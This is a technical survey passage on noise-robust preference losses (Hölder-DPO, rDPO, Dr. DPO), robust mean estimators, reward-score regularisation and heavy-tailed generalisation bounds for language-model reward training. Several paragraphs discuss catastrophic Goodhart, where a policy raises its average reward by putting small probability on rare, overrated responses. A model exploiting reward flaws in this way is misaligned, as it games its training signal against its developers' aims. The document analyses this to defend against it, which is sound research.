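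Their contamination model draws each comparison from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and from a distribution of flipped labels with probability ε, where ε is below one half. Under this model, the influence of the flipped labels is proportional to the average of

σ(g)^γ · (1 − σ(g)) · (gradient of g).

DPO has the same expression without the factor σ(g)^γ. As the gap that a flipped label contradicts grows, 1 − σ(g) tends to 1 and σ(g)^γ tends to zero. If the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities is bounded, the label's influence on the loss with this factor also tends to zero, so that loss is redescending.

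The table compares a label's weight on a tied pair with its weight when it contradicts a gap of 10. Each gap is in the unit of its own link, and the Dr. DPO row assumes an average fitted probability of 0.8.

| Loss | Tied pair | Contradicts a gap of 10 | Limit for very large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal link | 0.80 | 10.1 | None |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.63 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Logistic link (Bradley-Terry, DPO) | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1 |
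| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| ROPO's loss, main setting | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outlier term, λ = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Cauchy link | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Likelihood with flips, ε = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.31 | 0.00006 | 0 |
| Hölder-type, γ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.00005 | 0 |

The normal link is much less robust than the logistic link because large reversals are nearly impossible under normal noise, so any that occur shift the fit a long way. The Cauchy weight falls too slowly to cancel the effect of an extreme feature difference. In the last three rows, the weight falls exponentially, which is fast enough to cancel that effect.

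The loss that Fujisawa and colleagues actually train differs from the theoretical one. The term ∫q^(1+γ) runs over all possible comparisons, and they replace it with an average over the recorded ones, an approximation they describe as coarse. The loss for one comparison becomes

−(1 + γ)·σ(g)^γ + γ·σ(g)^(1+γ),

and its weight is proportional to σ(g)^γ·(1 − σ(g))².

This substitution changes what the loss estimates. For one pair with many answers and a fitted gap Δ, a vote against the higher-scored response has exp((2 − γ)Δ) times the weight of a vote for it, compared with exp(Δ) times under maximum likelihood. At γ = 1 the two ratios are equal, and the fit recovers the correct gap. For other values of γ below 2, the fitted gap is the correct one divided by 2 − γ, so γ = 1.5 doubles it. At the default, γ = 2, votes on both sides have equal weight, so the gap grows without limit in favor of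 the response with more votes, as with ROPO's bounded term.

The rewards will not become infinite in a network with shared parameters and a limited number of training steps. But with the default setting, the policy learns which response most people prefer and little about the size of that preference. A developer can get calibrated reward gaps by using γ = 1 or keeping the full sum over both labels.

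### Estimating the share of wrong labels

Hölder-DPO also estimates ε without a separate clean dataset. Fujisawa and colleagues multiply the model by a free constant ξ. If the flipped labels have almost no effect, the scaled model is effectively fitted to only the clean part of the data, which has total probability 1 − ε, so the best ξ should be close to 1 − ε.

The formula for the best ξ is the average of σ(g)^γ over the data divided by ∫σ(g)^(1+γ). With recorded comparisons in place of the integral, the result can never fall below 1, since no probability exceeds 1, and it would always imply that every label is clean. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply it by the average fitted probability:

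clean share = (average of σ(g)) · (average of σ(g)^γ) / (average of σ(g)^(1+γ)).

If the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped label 0, this formula returns the correct share. The method then ranks the comparisons by σ(g) and marks the lowest as mislabelled, up to the estimated number.

This reasoning depends on the tail assumption that a model of the clean data gives flipped labels almost no probability. The assumption fails for pairs on which people often disagree. With γ = 2 and pairs where 70 per cent of people prefer A, the average of σ(g)² under the correct model is 0.37 for clean labels and 0.21 for flipped ones. For pairs with a 99 per cent preference, the averages are 0.97 and 0.01, so the assumption holds well.

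Ordinary disagreement can also look like contamination. Suppose no label is wrong and people split 75 to 25 on every pair. If the model reproduces those preferences exactly, the formula with γ = 2 gives an estimate of 15 per cent wrong labels. If training has pushed the fitted probabilities to 0 and 1, the estimate is 25 per cent, which is the whole minority. The method's estimate of about 25 per cent for the HH data therefore does not prove contamination.

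### Experiments with Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues first reused the film-review design of Chowdhury and colleagues, including the language model, classifier and rule for dropping close pairs. They flipped 10 to 40 per cent of the labels and ran ten trials at each level. Hölder-DPO had the highest average gold score at every level, ahead of DPO, label smoothing, rDPO and Dr. DPO. Its results with 40 per cent of labels flipped depended on γ.

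| γ | Average gold score | Estimated share of wrong labels | Share of marked labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% |

With 10,000 training pairs, the default setting marks about 2,370, of which about 2,200 are wrong, or only 55 per cent of the 4,000 flipped labels. After the marked pairs are removed, 24 per cent of the remaining labels are still wrong. At γ = 6 the method finds 86 per cent of the flips but also discards about 690 correct labels. The estimated share of wrong labels rises with γ above 2, so when the true share is unknown, the estimate depends partly on the choice of γ.

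A second experiment used Golden HH, a version of the HH data in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses, with 42,500 training pairs and 2,310 test examples. Fujisawa and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2, with up to 40 per cent of the labels flipped, and GPT-4 compared the models' responses with its own earlier ones. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rates, and with Phi-2 it was the only method to pass 50 per cent. It also detected the flipped labels almost perfectly. The task suits the method, though, because GPT-4's response usually differs clearly from the weaker one it is paired with, so a flipped label looks nearly impossible.

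The third experiment used larger models and OASST1, a set of multilingual conversations, with 40 per cent of the labels flipped. On the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-8B, the win rates were 63.1 per cent for Hölder-DPO, 60.6 for Dr. DPO and 58.0 for DPO. On the 12-billion-parameter NeMo-12B, they were 64.7, 62.0 and 60.2 respectively. Dr. DPO came second on both models, as expected if it also discounts implausible labels.

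Fujisawa and colleagues also used the method to clean the original HH data. Every loss they tried had a higher win rate after they removed the marked comparisons, and DPO and Dr. DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. For real data this may be the most useful result, because developers can filter with one loss and then fit the reward with another that preserves the size of the gaps. The higher win rates do not prove that the removed labels were wrong, because removing confusing or harmful prompts, where both responses were poor, could also raise them.

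### Local minima

A redescending loss gives little weight to any label that contradicts the current model, including correct ones. If early training leaves a reward gap of 5 in the wrong direction, a correct label on that pair has a weight of about 0.00004 with γ = 2, compared with 0.993 under DPO, so it does little to correct the error.

In DPO, the starting point reduces this danger. The policy begins as the reference policy, so every implied reward gap is zero and every label has equal weight. If most labels on similar pairs are correct, they determine the direction of training before the discounting becomes strong. A developer could also begin with maximum likelihood and switch to a redescending loss later. Neither approach helps in a region of the data where most labels are wrong.

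### Sincere minority preferences

A label can look implausible because the annotator holds an uncommon view. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators prefer brief answers to medical questions and 30 per cent prefer detailed ones. With β = 1, the best policy for the Bradley-Terry reward multiplies the odds of the brief answer by 7/3. If a loss pushes the fitted preference to 100 per cent, those odds grow without limit and the detailed answer disappears. Noise correction can have the same effect. For example, rDPO with ε = 0.1 turns a sincere 90 to 10 split into a fitted preference of 100 per cent.

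Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the majority opinion as the truth and departures from it as noise. They defend this for tasks such as removing toxic content or following instructions, where most people share a standard. They consider it inappropriate and possibly harmful for opinion formation and deliberation, and recommend methods that protect under-represented groups there. They add that, as Arrow proved in 1950, no rule for combining different people's preferences can satisfy every reasonable requirement. Liang and colleagues offer a partial remedy. The DPO term in their loss softens the fitted preferences, which they suggest could avoid discrimination against minorities.

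Maximum likelihood also has difficulty with divided groups, because it fits one reward to everyone, but it preserves the share of people on each side of a pair, which a reward fitted at γ = 2 does not. The objection is therefore strongest against automatic deletion. When annotators have identifiers, a developer can check whether the marked labels are scattered at random, as misclicks would be, or come repeatedly from the same people on the same kinds of question. The developer can't make this check when each pair has only one answer and no record of who gave it.

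### Comparisons between the losses

Most published rankings of these losses come from the teams that proposed them, and the rankings conflict. The table compares the performance of rDPO and DPO when 40 per cent of the labels were flipped.

| Test | Tested by | DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 large (gold score) | Chowdhury and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B (win rate) | Liang and colleagues | 82.7% | 83.2% |
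| Forum summaries, Llama-2-7B (win rate) | Liang and colleagues | 35.2% | 46.0% |
| OASST1, Ministral-8B (win rate) | Fujisawa and colleagues | 58.0% | 57.4% |

rDPO's large advantage in its proposers' own test shrinks or vanishes in two of the three other tests. Two of the tests use film reviews and have nearly the same design, yet Chowdhury and colleagues report 0.99 for rDPO, while Fujisawa and colleagues report a result below the 0.94 of their own method. Differences in tuning could explain the gap. Liang and colleagues note that rDPO tolerates noise only when its parameter ε equals the true flip rate, which a developer rarely knows.

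All four tests add random flips to existing labels, the kind of error that rDPO assumes. Kim and colleagues also simulate their noise, by mixing a reward model's preference probabilities with the reverse probabilities. Random flips favour the noise-corrected losses, and clear-cut pairs favour the redescending ones. Errors concentrated on closely matched pairs, or shared by many annotators, would suit neither type of loss. None of these tests includes human labels with independently verified errors.

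## Which estimators cope with extreme features, gradients and scores?

A robust loss limits the weight of an implausible label, but not the size of the feature difference multiplied by that weight. Numerical rewards can be just as extreme. The simplest version of the problem is estimating the mean of numbers that are occasionally very large.

### How badly the average can fail

Suppose we average 1,000 independent draws of a quantity with variance 1. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average is within 1/√(1,000δ) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. When δ is 0.001, this distance is 1.0, compared with about 0.1 for normal draws.

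Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, explain that Chebyshev's guarantee is essentially the best available for the sample average if we know only that the variance is finite. For example, a variable that is almost always 0, but equals 1,000 or −1,000 once in a million draws, has a variance of 1. A sample of 1,000 draws has a 0.1 per cent chance of including an extreme value, which would move the average by 1.

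If δ is the allowed probability of failure and n is the number of draws, no estimator can guarantee an error below √(ln(1/δ)/n) for every distribution with variance 1. In this example the limit is 0.083, and several robust estimators come within a constant factor of it. Their advantage over the sample mean grows as δ shrinks. When δ is one in a million, Chebyshev's bound on the sample mean's error is 32, while the limit is 0.12.

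### Four robust means

The values 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 2, 2 and 100 have a mean of 12.9. Without the 100, the mean is 2.

**Truncation** replaces every value beyond a cut-off with the cut-off. With a cut-off of 10, the mean of the nine values is 2.9. Truncation biases the mean towards the centre of the data, but the bias is limited if the variance is finite. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, capping values at ±c changes the mean by at most 1/(4c). A higher cut-off reduces the bias but leaves more noise. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a version that sets the cut-offs from one half of the data and averages the truncated values of the other half. Their proof uses large constants, so with 1,000 draws in total it guarantees an error of at most 1.2 at δ = 0.001, which is worse than Chebyshev's bound. At δ = 0.000001 it guarantees at most 1.6, compared with 32 for Chebyshev.

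**Median-of-means** divides the data into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the averages. The blocks (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 100) have means of 2, 2 and 34.7. The outlier distorts only one mean, so the estimate is 2. With 1,000 draws and a failure probability of 0.001, the theory uses 56 blocks and guarantees an error of at most about 0.47.

Median-of-means also works when the variance is infinite, as long as some moment of order above 1 is finite. If the moment of order 1.5 is finite, the error falls as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times when the variance is finite. No estimator has a faster rate for all such distributions. Its bias comes from skewness. When the right tail is heavy, most block means are below the true mean, and so is their median.

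**Catoni's estimator** changes the equation that defines the average. The average is the value y at which the differences Xᵢ − y sum to zero. Catoni instead solves

Σ ψ(s(Xᵢ − y)) = 0, where ψ(u) = ln(1 + u + u²/2) for u ≥ 0 and ψ(−u) = −ψ(u).

The function ψ(u), which Catoni calls an influence function, is close to u when u is small but grows only logarithmically when u is large. With the scale s set to 1, the solution for the nine values is about 3.3. There, the outlier contributes 8.5 to the sum instead of 97, and the other eight values together contribute −8.5.

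A smaller scale brings the estimate closer to the ordinary average; with s = 0.1 it is 7.1. A larger scale reduces the effect of outliers but adds bias when the data are skewed. For variance σ², the error bound is roughly

sσ²/2 + ln(1/δ)/(ns),

where the first term limits the bias and the second the random error. The two are equal when s = √(2·ln(1/δ)/(nσ²)). For 1,000 draws with variance 1, the best scale is about 0.12 and the guaranteed error is also about 0.12. Values within eight standard deviations of the centre then count almost in full, while a single value of 1,000 moves the estimate by about 0.07 instead of 1.0.

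Setting the scale requires the variance or an upper bound on it, although Catoni also gives a way to choose the scale from the data. *A generalized Catoni's M-estimator under finite α-th moment assumption* (2020) extends the method to distributions with infinite variance but a finite moment of order α between 1 and 2. The best scale also depends on δ, as does the number of blocks in median-of-means. Lugosi and Mendelson show that this dependence is unavoidable if we know only that the variance is finite, because no single estimator is then near-optimal across a wide range of confidence levels.

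**The log-sum-exponential estimator** comes from Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*. For positive values z₁, …, zₙ and a negative constant λ, it is

(1/λ) · ln[(exp(λz₁) + … + exp(λzₙ))/n].

With λ = −0.1, a value of 2 contributes exp(−0.2) = 0.82 to the sum, and the outlier contributes exp(−10) = 0.00005. The nine terms average 0.730, so the estimate is −10·ln(0.730), or about 3.2. The estimate never exceeds the ordinary average, so it is biased downwards. The theory requires a finite moment of some order above 1.

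The table shows what happens if the outlier is 10,000 instead of 100.

| Estimator | Outlier of 100 | Outlier of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 12.9 | 1,113 |
| Truncation at 10 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Median-of-means, three blocks | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Catoni, s = 1 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Log-sum-exponential, λ = −0.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

If the outlier is an error, an estimate near 2 is right. If it is a genuine draw from a heavy-tailed distribution, the true mean may be well above 2, and all four methods introduce some bias to make the estimate more stable.

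Behnamnia and colleagues measured this trade-off on a power-law distribution with mean 1 and infinite variance. Over 10,000 samples of 1,000 draws each, the log-sum-exponential estimator with λ = −0.1 underestimated the mean by 0.16 on average, while the ordinary average was almost unbiased. However, the log-sum-exponential estimator had a mean squared error of 0.06, against 1.02 for the ordinary average. The ordinary average's true mean squared error is infinite, so the 1.02 depends on how many samples were used. With 10,000 draws per sample, the log-sum-exponential estimator's bias was still 0.16, because it disappears only if λ moves towards zero as the data grow.

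### Robust means of reward scores

Behnamnia and colleagues designed their estimator to evaluate a new policy using responses from an old one. The standard method multiplies each reward by the ratio of the response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, so if the new policy makes a response 1,000 times as likely, its reward is multiplied by 1,000. The product can be heavy-tailed even if the reward is bounded.

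A robust mean would also reduce what a policy gains from rare, overrated responses. In the earlier example of catastrophic Goodhart, a policy gave a probability of 10⁻⁴ to responses that scored over a million, which raised its average reward by about 200. The same change raises the log-sum-exponential objective with λ = −0.1 by at most about 0.001. The objective would discount rare, excellent responses in the same way.

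The estimator protects only against large positive values. If the outlier among the nine values is −100, the ordinary average is −9.3 and the log-sum-exponential estimate is −78. Adding a constant to make every value positive doesn't help, because the estimate shifts by the same constant. This weakness matters for language models because several of the reward models measured so far have a longer tail of low scores than of high ones.

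Behnamnia and colleagues tested their estimator on synthetic data and images, not language-model rewards. In one test, a policy had to identify handwritten characters, earning 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With 10 per cent of the rewards flipped, the policy trained with their estimator was 89.3 per cent accurate, compared with 89.1 per cent for the best competing estimator. With half of the rewards flipped, their estimator reached 88.7 per cent and the best competitor 88.8 per cent.

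### Shrinking features before a logistic fit

Zhu (2017), in *Taming the heavy-tailed features by shrinkage and clipping*, truncates the features in a class of models that includes logistic regression. For a comparison with feature-difference vector x, the size of x is defined as (x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + …)^(1/4). Zhu shrinks any x larger than a threshold τ to size τ, keeping its direction, and then maximises the usual likelihood.

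The theory requires finite fourth moments and features with mean zero. Comparisons meet the mean-zero condition if the order of the two responses is random. With n observations, the threshold grows in proportion to (n/ln n)^(1/4), so the bias shrinks as n grows. With d features, the error in the weights is of order √(d·ln n/n), which is close to the order √(d/n) for bounded features.

In an earlier example with one feature, the fitted weight fell from 1 to about 0.45 when one comparison in a thousand had a feature difference of 100 and the wrong label. If the constant in Zhu's threshold is 1, τ is about 3.5 for 1,000 comparisons. Shrinkage then reduces the mislabelled comparison's feature difference to 3.5, and the weight falls only to about 0.98. Shrinkage also distorts correctly labelled pairs with large feature differences. Their labels are more one-sided than the shrunken features imply,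 which pushes the weights up slightly.

To handle randomly flipped labels, Zhu combines shrinkage with a noise-corrected loss of the same form as rDPO's. In one test, a logistic model distinguished handwritten 4s from 9s using features from a neural network. With 40 per cent of the training labels flipped, shrinking the features reduced the test error from 3.1 to 0.9 per cent. With no flips, it raised the error from 0.5 to 0.8 per cent.

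Shrinking features during fitting protects the weights but not the scores. If developers later apply the weights to raw features, a policy can still earn an extreme reward by finding a response with an extreme feature. To prevent this, they would have to shrink the features of every response that the reward model scores, in training and in use.

### Median-of-means for a whole fit

Median-of-means can also be applied to fitted models by splitting the comparisons into blocks, fitting a reward to each, and keeping the fit closest to most of the others. According to *ℓ1-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2018), Hsu and Sabato introduced this extension, but the guarantees available by 2018 covered only the squared loss and strongly convex losses, whose curvature never falls below some positive minimum.

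The Bradley-Terry loss is not strongly convex, because its curvature tends to zero as the reward gap grows. A penalty on the squared weights restores a minimum curvature but shrinks the rewards. Smaller blocks are more likely to be perfectly separable, in which case the unpenalised estimate is infinite. Two neural networks can give the same scores with very different parameters, so the distance between their parameters is a poor measure of whether they agree.

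### A robust gradient step

Developers can avoid comparing whole fits by making each gradient step robust. Let w be the current weights and xᵢ the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one in comparison i. One step with median-of-means is as follows:

1. Compute the pull of each comparison, pᵢ = (1 − σ(w·xᵢ))·xᵢ.
2. Divide the comparisons at random into k blocks and average the pulls in each block.
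3. For each weight, take the median of the k block averages. Call the resulting vector m.
4. Replace w with w + ηm, where η is the step size.

Suppose there is one feature, w = 0.5 and η = 1, and the last of six comparisons has an extreme feature difference and the wrong label.

| Block | Feature differences | Pulls | Block average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 0.38, 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 0.38, 0.55 | 0.46 |
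| 3 | 2, −100 | 0.54, −100 | −49.7 |

The median is 0.46, so the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.96. The ordinary average of the six pulls is −16.3, which would lower the weight to −15.8 and reverse the ranking of every pair.

Clipping each pull to a size of at most 1 gives an average of 0.23 and a new weight of 0.73. Developers who train neural networks more often clip the average gradient of the whole batch, which limits the length of the step without changing its direction. In this example, batch clipping turns −16.3 into −1 and still moves the weight the wrong way. Catoni's estimator with s = 1 gives −1.7, which is also in the wrong direction, because six comparisons are too few to outweigh even the logarithm of such an outlier.

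Clipping each comparison's gradient requires computing every gradient separately, which takes a lot of computation in a large network. The block method requires only k gradients. When there are many weights, the choice of median matters. Lugosi and Mendelson note that vectors have several definitions of a median, none of them standard. The simplest is to take the median separately for each weight, as above.

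Robust gradients can also discard the rare votes for the less popular option, which keep the fitted reward gap finite. If 99 per cent of people prefer A to B, about 90 per cent of blocks of ten votes contain no vote for B. The median block's gradient then always increases the gap, so the fitted gap grows without limit. Each block must be large enough to contain a typical number of votes for B.

Xie and colleagues propose NormBT, a less drastic method specifically for reward models. It normalises the Bradley-Terry loss to counter the effect of feature distance on the gradient.

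### Learning from numerical rewards

The closest worked-out theory for heavy-tailed rewards is for contextual bandits, where a learner repeatedly sees a situation, chooses an action, and observes a numerical reward for that action only. The learner's regret is the total expected reward lost by not always choosing the best action. Standard upper bounds on regret grow in proportion to the range R of the rewards, even if extreme rewards are rare.

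Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards*, replace most of this dependence on the range with a dependence on the variance. Let f and f′ be two candidate reward functions, evaluated at the chosen action, and let y be the observed reward. The difference between their squared errors is

(f − y)² − (f′ − y)² = (f − f′)² + 2(f − f′)(f′ − y).

Only the last term contains the noise in y, so Ye and colleagues estimate its average with Catoni's method and compute the rest exactly. The algorithm keeps every candidate that is close to the best fit, then chooses the action with the highest reward under any of them.

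When the variance in each round is known, the main term of the regret bound grows with the square root of the summed variances and depends only logarithmically on the reward range R. If rewards range up to 1,000 but have a standard deviation of 1, this term is about 1,000 times smaller than in a standard bound, ignoring constants and logarithms. When the variances are unknown, the bound also depends on the fourth moment. The theory still assumes that R is finite. The best fit can be hard to compute, so Ye and colleagues give an easier alternative.

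The method doesn't carry over directly to comparisons. The answers are already bounded, so a robust average of them gains nothing, and Catoni's estimator cannot correct a wrong link. It could help with the log-likelihood, however. The losses of two candidate rewards on one comparison can differ by as much as the reward gaps they assign, which may be very large. A Catoni average of these differences would limit the effect of any single comparison but, like robust gradients, would also discount informative reversals. The regret bounds of Ye and colleagues don't cover this case.

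### Limiting the scores of neural reward models

Developers can also limit the scores directly. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, studied how scores grow during training. In their runs, the weight vector that turns final-layer features into a score kept a length near 1, while the distance between the feature vectors of the chosen and rejected responses kept growing and its distribution became more right-skewed. The scores were still bounded; in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the feature vectors had lengths of about 91 to 93, so no score could go much beyond ±93.

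Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

λ · (average score of all responses in the batch)².

By this formula, a pair with scores of 50 and −50 incurs no penalty, because the average is zero. The penalty acts on the overall level of the scores, which comparisons do not determine, and affects the gaps between scores only through the network's shared parameters. But Hong and colleagues also give a gradient proportional to each response's own score. That gradient corresponds to a different penalty, the average of the squared scores, which would be 2,500 for the same pair and would restrain large gaps directly. The paper therefore does not make clear which penalty produced the results.

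In the first experiments, another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the preferences and the gold scores. Hong and colleagues trained reward models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 51,200 comparisons and tested them on new prompts and on responses from language models absent from the training data. In every setting, the penalised models agreed with the gold scores more closely than models trained with the plain loss or three alternatives. When the researchers trained a policy on each kind of reward, its gold score stopped improving in the second half of training with the plain loss but continued to rise with the penalty.

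They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a public preference dataset and tested it on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs, some of which differ only subtly.

| Penalty weight λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

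The penalty improved accuracy on hard pairs and reduced it on easy ones, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. Hong and colleagues consider this tradeoff worthwhile because earlier work on RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a trained policy performs.

They also report that training a policy on the penalised reward raised its length-corrected win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 8.41 to 9.02 per cent, a relative increase of 7 per cent. Average output length fell by much more, from 2,180 to 1,337. These experiments test the penalty on real reward models, but they measure accuracy and policy quality, and don't show whether the penalty makes the tail of the scores lighter.

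*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) limits the gap between reward scores with a KL term in the training objective. The best fitted preference then stays strictly between 0 and 100 per cent even if all the answers on a pair agree, so the gap stays finite. The proof treats the outputs for each pair as free parameters, but in a real network the outputs for all pairs depend on shared parameters.

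*BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tested a similar penalty that pulls the chosen and rejected scores towards zero, with weights of up to 0.1, but its default training recipe uses no regularisation.

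## Why do information-theoretic bounds fail under heavy tails, and what replaces them?

Robust estimators reduce the effect of extreme data on a fit, but a fitted model still tends to perform better on its training data than on new data. The generalisation gap is the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. Information-theoretic results bound this gap in terms of how much information the fitted model contains about its training data. The usual bounds assume light tails and can fail under heavy tails, because a model that contains very little information about its training data can still have a large gap.

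### Selection bias and mutual information

In the simplest case, a developer chooses among n equally good candidates whose scores X₁, …, Xₙ are pure noise with mean zero. A developer who picks candidate W for its high score will overestimate it, and the average overestimate, E[X_W], is the selection bias. Picking the highest of 100 standard normal scores gives a bias of about 2.5, while picking without looking at the scores gives none.

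The mutual information I(W;S) measures how much the choice W depends on the data S. It is the KL divergence of P from Q, where P is the actual joint distribution of choice and data, and Q is the distribution that results from pairing each choice with a fresh dataset. It is zero if the developer ignores the scores. If the developer always picks the highest of n independent scores, it is ln n, or 4.6 nats for 100 candidates.

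According to *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* (2018), Russo and Zou used mutual information to bound the generalisation gap when the set of possible models is finite. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) extended the result to infinite sets, which arise whenever models have continuous parameters.

### Deriving the classical bound

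The derivation starts from the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. For any function g,

E_P[g] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[exp(g)].

The proof starts by writing the expectation under Q as an expectation under P, which gives ln E_Q[exp(g)] ≥ ln E_P[exp(g − ln(P/Q))]. By Jensen's inequality, the right-hand side is at least E_P[g] − KL(P‖Q).

Now let G be the generalisation gap of the fitted model W on a dataset of n independent examples. Under Q the data are fresh, so G averages zero. Setting g = tG for a positive number t gives

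t·E_P[G] ≤ I(W;S) + ln E_Q[exp(tG)].

The last term is the logarithm of the gap's moment-generating function, and **this is the step that needs the MGF**. Suppose that for every fixed model, the loss minus its mean has an MGF of at most exp(σ²t²/2), as it would if the loss were normal with standard deviation σ. Since G averages n independent terms, its MGF is at most exp(σ²t²/(2n)), and so

E_P[G] ≤ I/t + tσ²/(2n).

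The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2nI)/σ, which gives the classical bound:

E_P[G] ≤ √(2σ²I/n).

A loss between 0 and 1 satisfies the sub-Gaussian assumption with σ = 1/2. If the mutual information between a model and its 10,000 training examples is 50 nats, the model's expected generalization gap is at most 0.05.

The bound is useless when the mutual information is infinite, as it is when the fitted model is a continuous function of the data with no added randomness. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) addresses part of this problem by measuring the information between the model and one training example at a time. *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* (2024) gives the resulting bound as the average of √(2σ²·I(W;Zᵢ)) over the examples Zᵢ. Suppose the fitted model is the average of 100 standard normal observations.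 Its mutual information with the whole dataset is infinite, but its mutual information with any one observation is only 0.005 nats, so the new bound is 0.1σ. This bound still requires the same light tails, and the 2024 paper adds that such bounds suffer from the large number of parameters in modern models.

### Which tail causes the problem?

If G has a heavy upper tail, E_Q[exp(tG)] is infinite for every positive t and the derivation gives no bound. But G is the expected loss minus the training loss, so its upper tail comes from unusually low training losses, and a loss that is never negative, such as the Bradley-Terry loss, cannot be extremely low.

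For such a loss, a bound of the classical form survives with a much weaker assumption. For x ≥ 0, exp(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2. Applying this to a non-negative loss ℓ shows that the MGF of E[ℓ] − ℓ is at most exp(t²·E[ℓ²]/2), and the rest of the derivation then gives

E_P[G] ≤ √(2·m·I/n),

where m is the largest value of E[ℓ²] over all fixed models. If every model's loss has the tail exp(−√x), for example, m is 24. With 10,000 examples and 50 nats of information, the expected gap is then at most 0.49.

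Heavy tails therefore don't invalidate every bound based on KL divergence. They matter when someone selects for high values of a heavy-tailed quantity, as in choosing responses by reward. They also matter when a bound limits how far the average training loss can be above or below the expected loss, because one extreme loss in the training data can put the average far above the expected loss.

### Little information, large bias

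In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Generalization for RLHF and SGLD*, a version of their paper on heavy-tailed rewards, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show that no proof can establish the KL bound in these cases. (SGLD is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a training method that adds random noise to each step.) Their example uses n independent scores with the Weibull tail exp(−x^θ), where θ is below 1. A selector picks the highest score with probability ε, and otherwise picks one at random.

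Always picking the highest-scoring of n candidates gives ln n nats of mutual information between the scores and the choice, so picking it with probability ε gives roughly ε·ln n. If ε = 1/ln n, the mutual information stays below 1 nat for any n. But the highest score grows in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ), so the selection bias grows as (ln n)^(1/θ − 1).

The table gives the mutual information and the average amount by which the selected score exceeds the mean score, for θ = 1/2 and for two light-tailed distributions.

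| Candidates | Mutual information (nats) | Bias, tail exp(−√x) | Bias, exponential | Bias, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 | 5.8 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 | 10.4 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.74 | 15.0 | 0.97 | 0.35 |

The mutual information depends only on the selector, so it is the same for all three distributions. The bias stays below 1 for exponential scores, shrinks for normal scores, and grows without limit for the heavy-tailed scores.

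The failure is clearer with a smaller ε. If θ = 1/2 and ε = 1/(ln n)^1.5, the mutual information tends to zero as n grows, but the bias still grows in proportion to √(ln n). The same combination of a tiny KL divergence and a huge average produces catastrophic Goodhart in policy training, with the policy as P and the reference policy as Q.

### Hölder's inequality and Rényi information

KL divergence is too small in this example because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio L = P/Q, so a very large ratio on a rare event adds little. The Rényi divergence of order α gives large ratios more weight:

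D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_Q[L^α], for α > 1.

In the earlier example of two policies with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the KL divergence was 0.37 nats. The Rényi divergence is 0.49 at order α = 2 and rises towards ln 1.8, or 0.59, as α grows. The Rényi information I_α(W;S) is the Rényi divergence between the same P and Q that define the mutual information.

Hölder's inequality turns this divergence into a bound without any MGF. The average of a non-negative quantity r under P equals the average of L·r under Q, so

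E_P[r] ≤ exp(((α − 1)/α)·I_α) · (E_Q[r^q])^(1/q), where q = α/(α − 1).

The Rényi bound covers some power laws because it requires only a certain moment of r to be finite, and the order α of the divergence determines which one. Order 2 requires the second moment, order 3 the moment of order 1.5, and order 1.5 the third moment. As α approaches 1, where Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence, the order of the required moment goes to infinity.

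At order 2, subtracting the mean gives a sharper form. If every fixed model's loss has a standard deviation of at most σ, the expected gap is at most

σ · √((exp(I₂) − 1)/n).

With 1 nat of information, this bound is 1.31σ/√n, slightly below the classical 1.41σ/√n. With 50 nats, the classical bound is 10σ/√n and this one is about 7 × 10¹⁰ σ/√n. This bound holds under much heavier tails, but it grows exponentially with the information.

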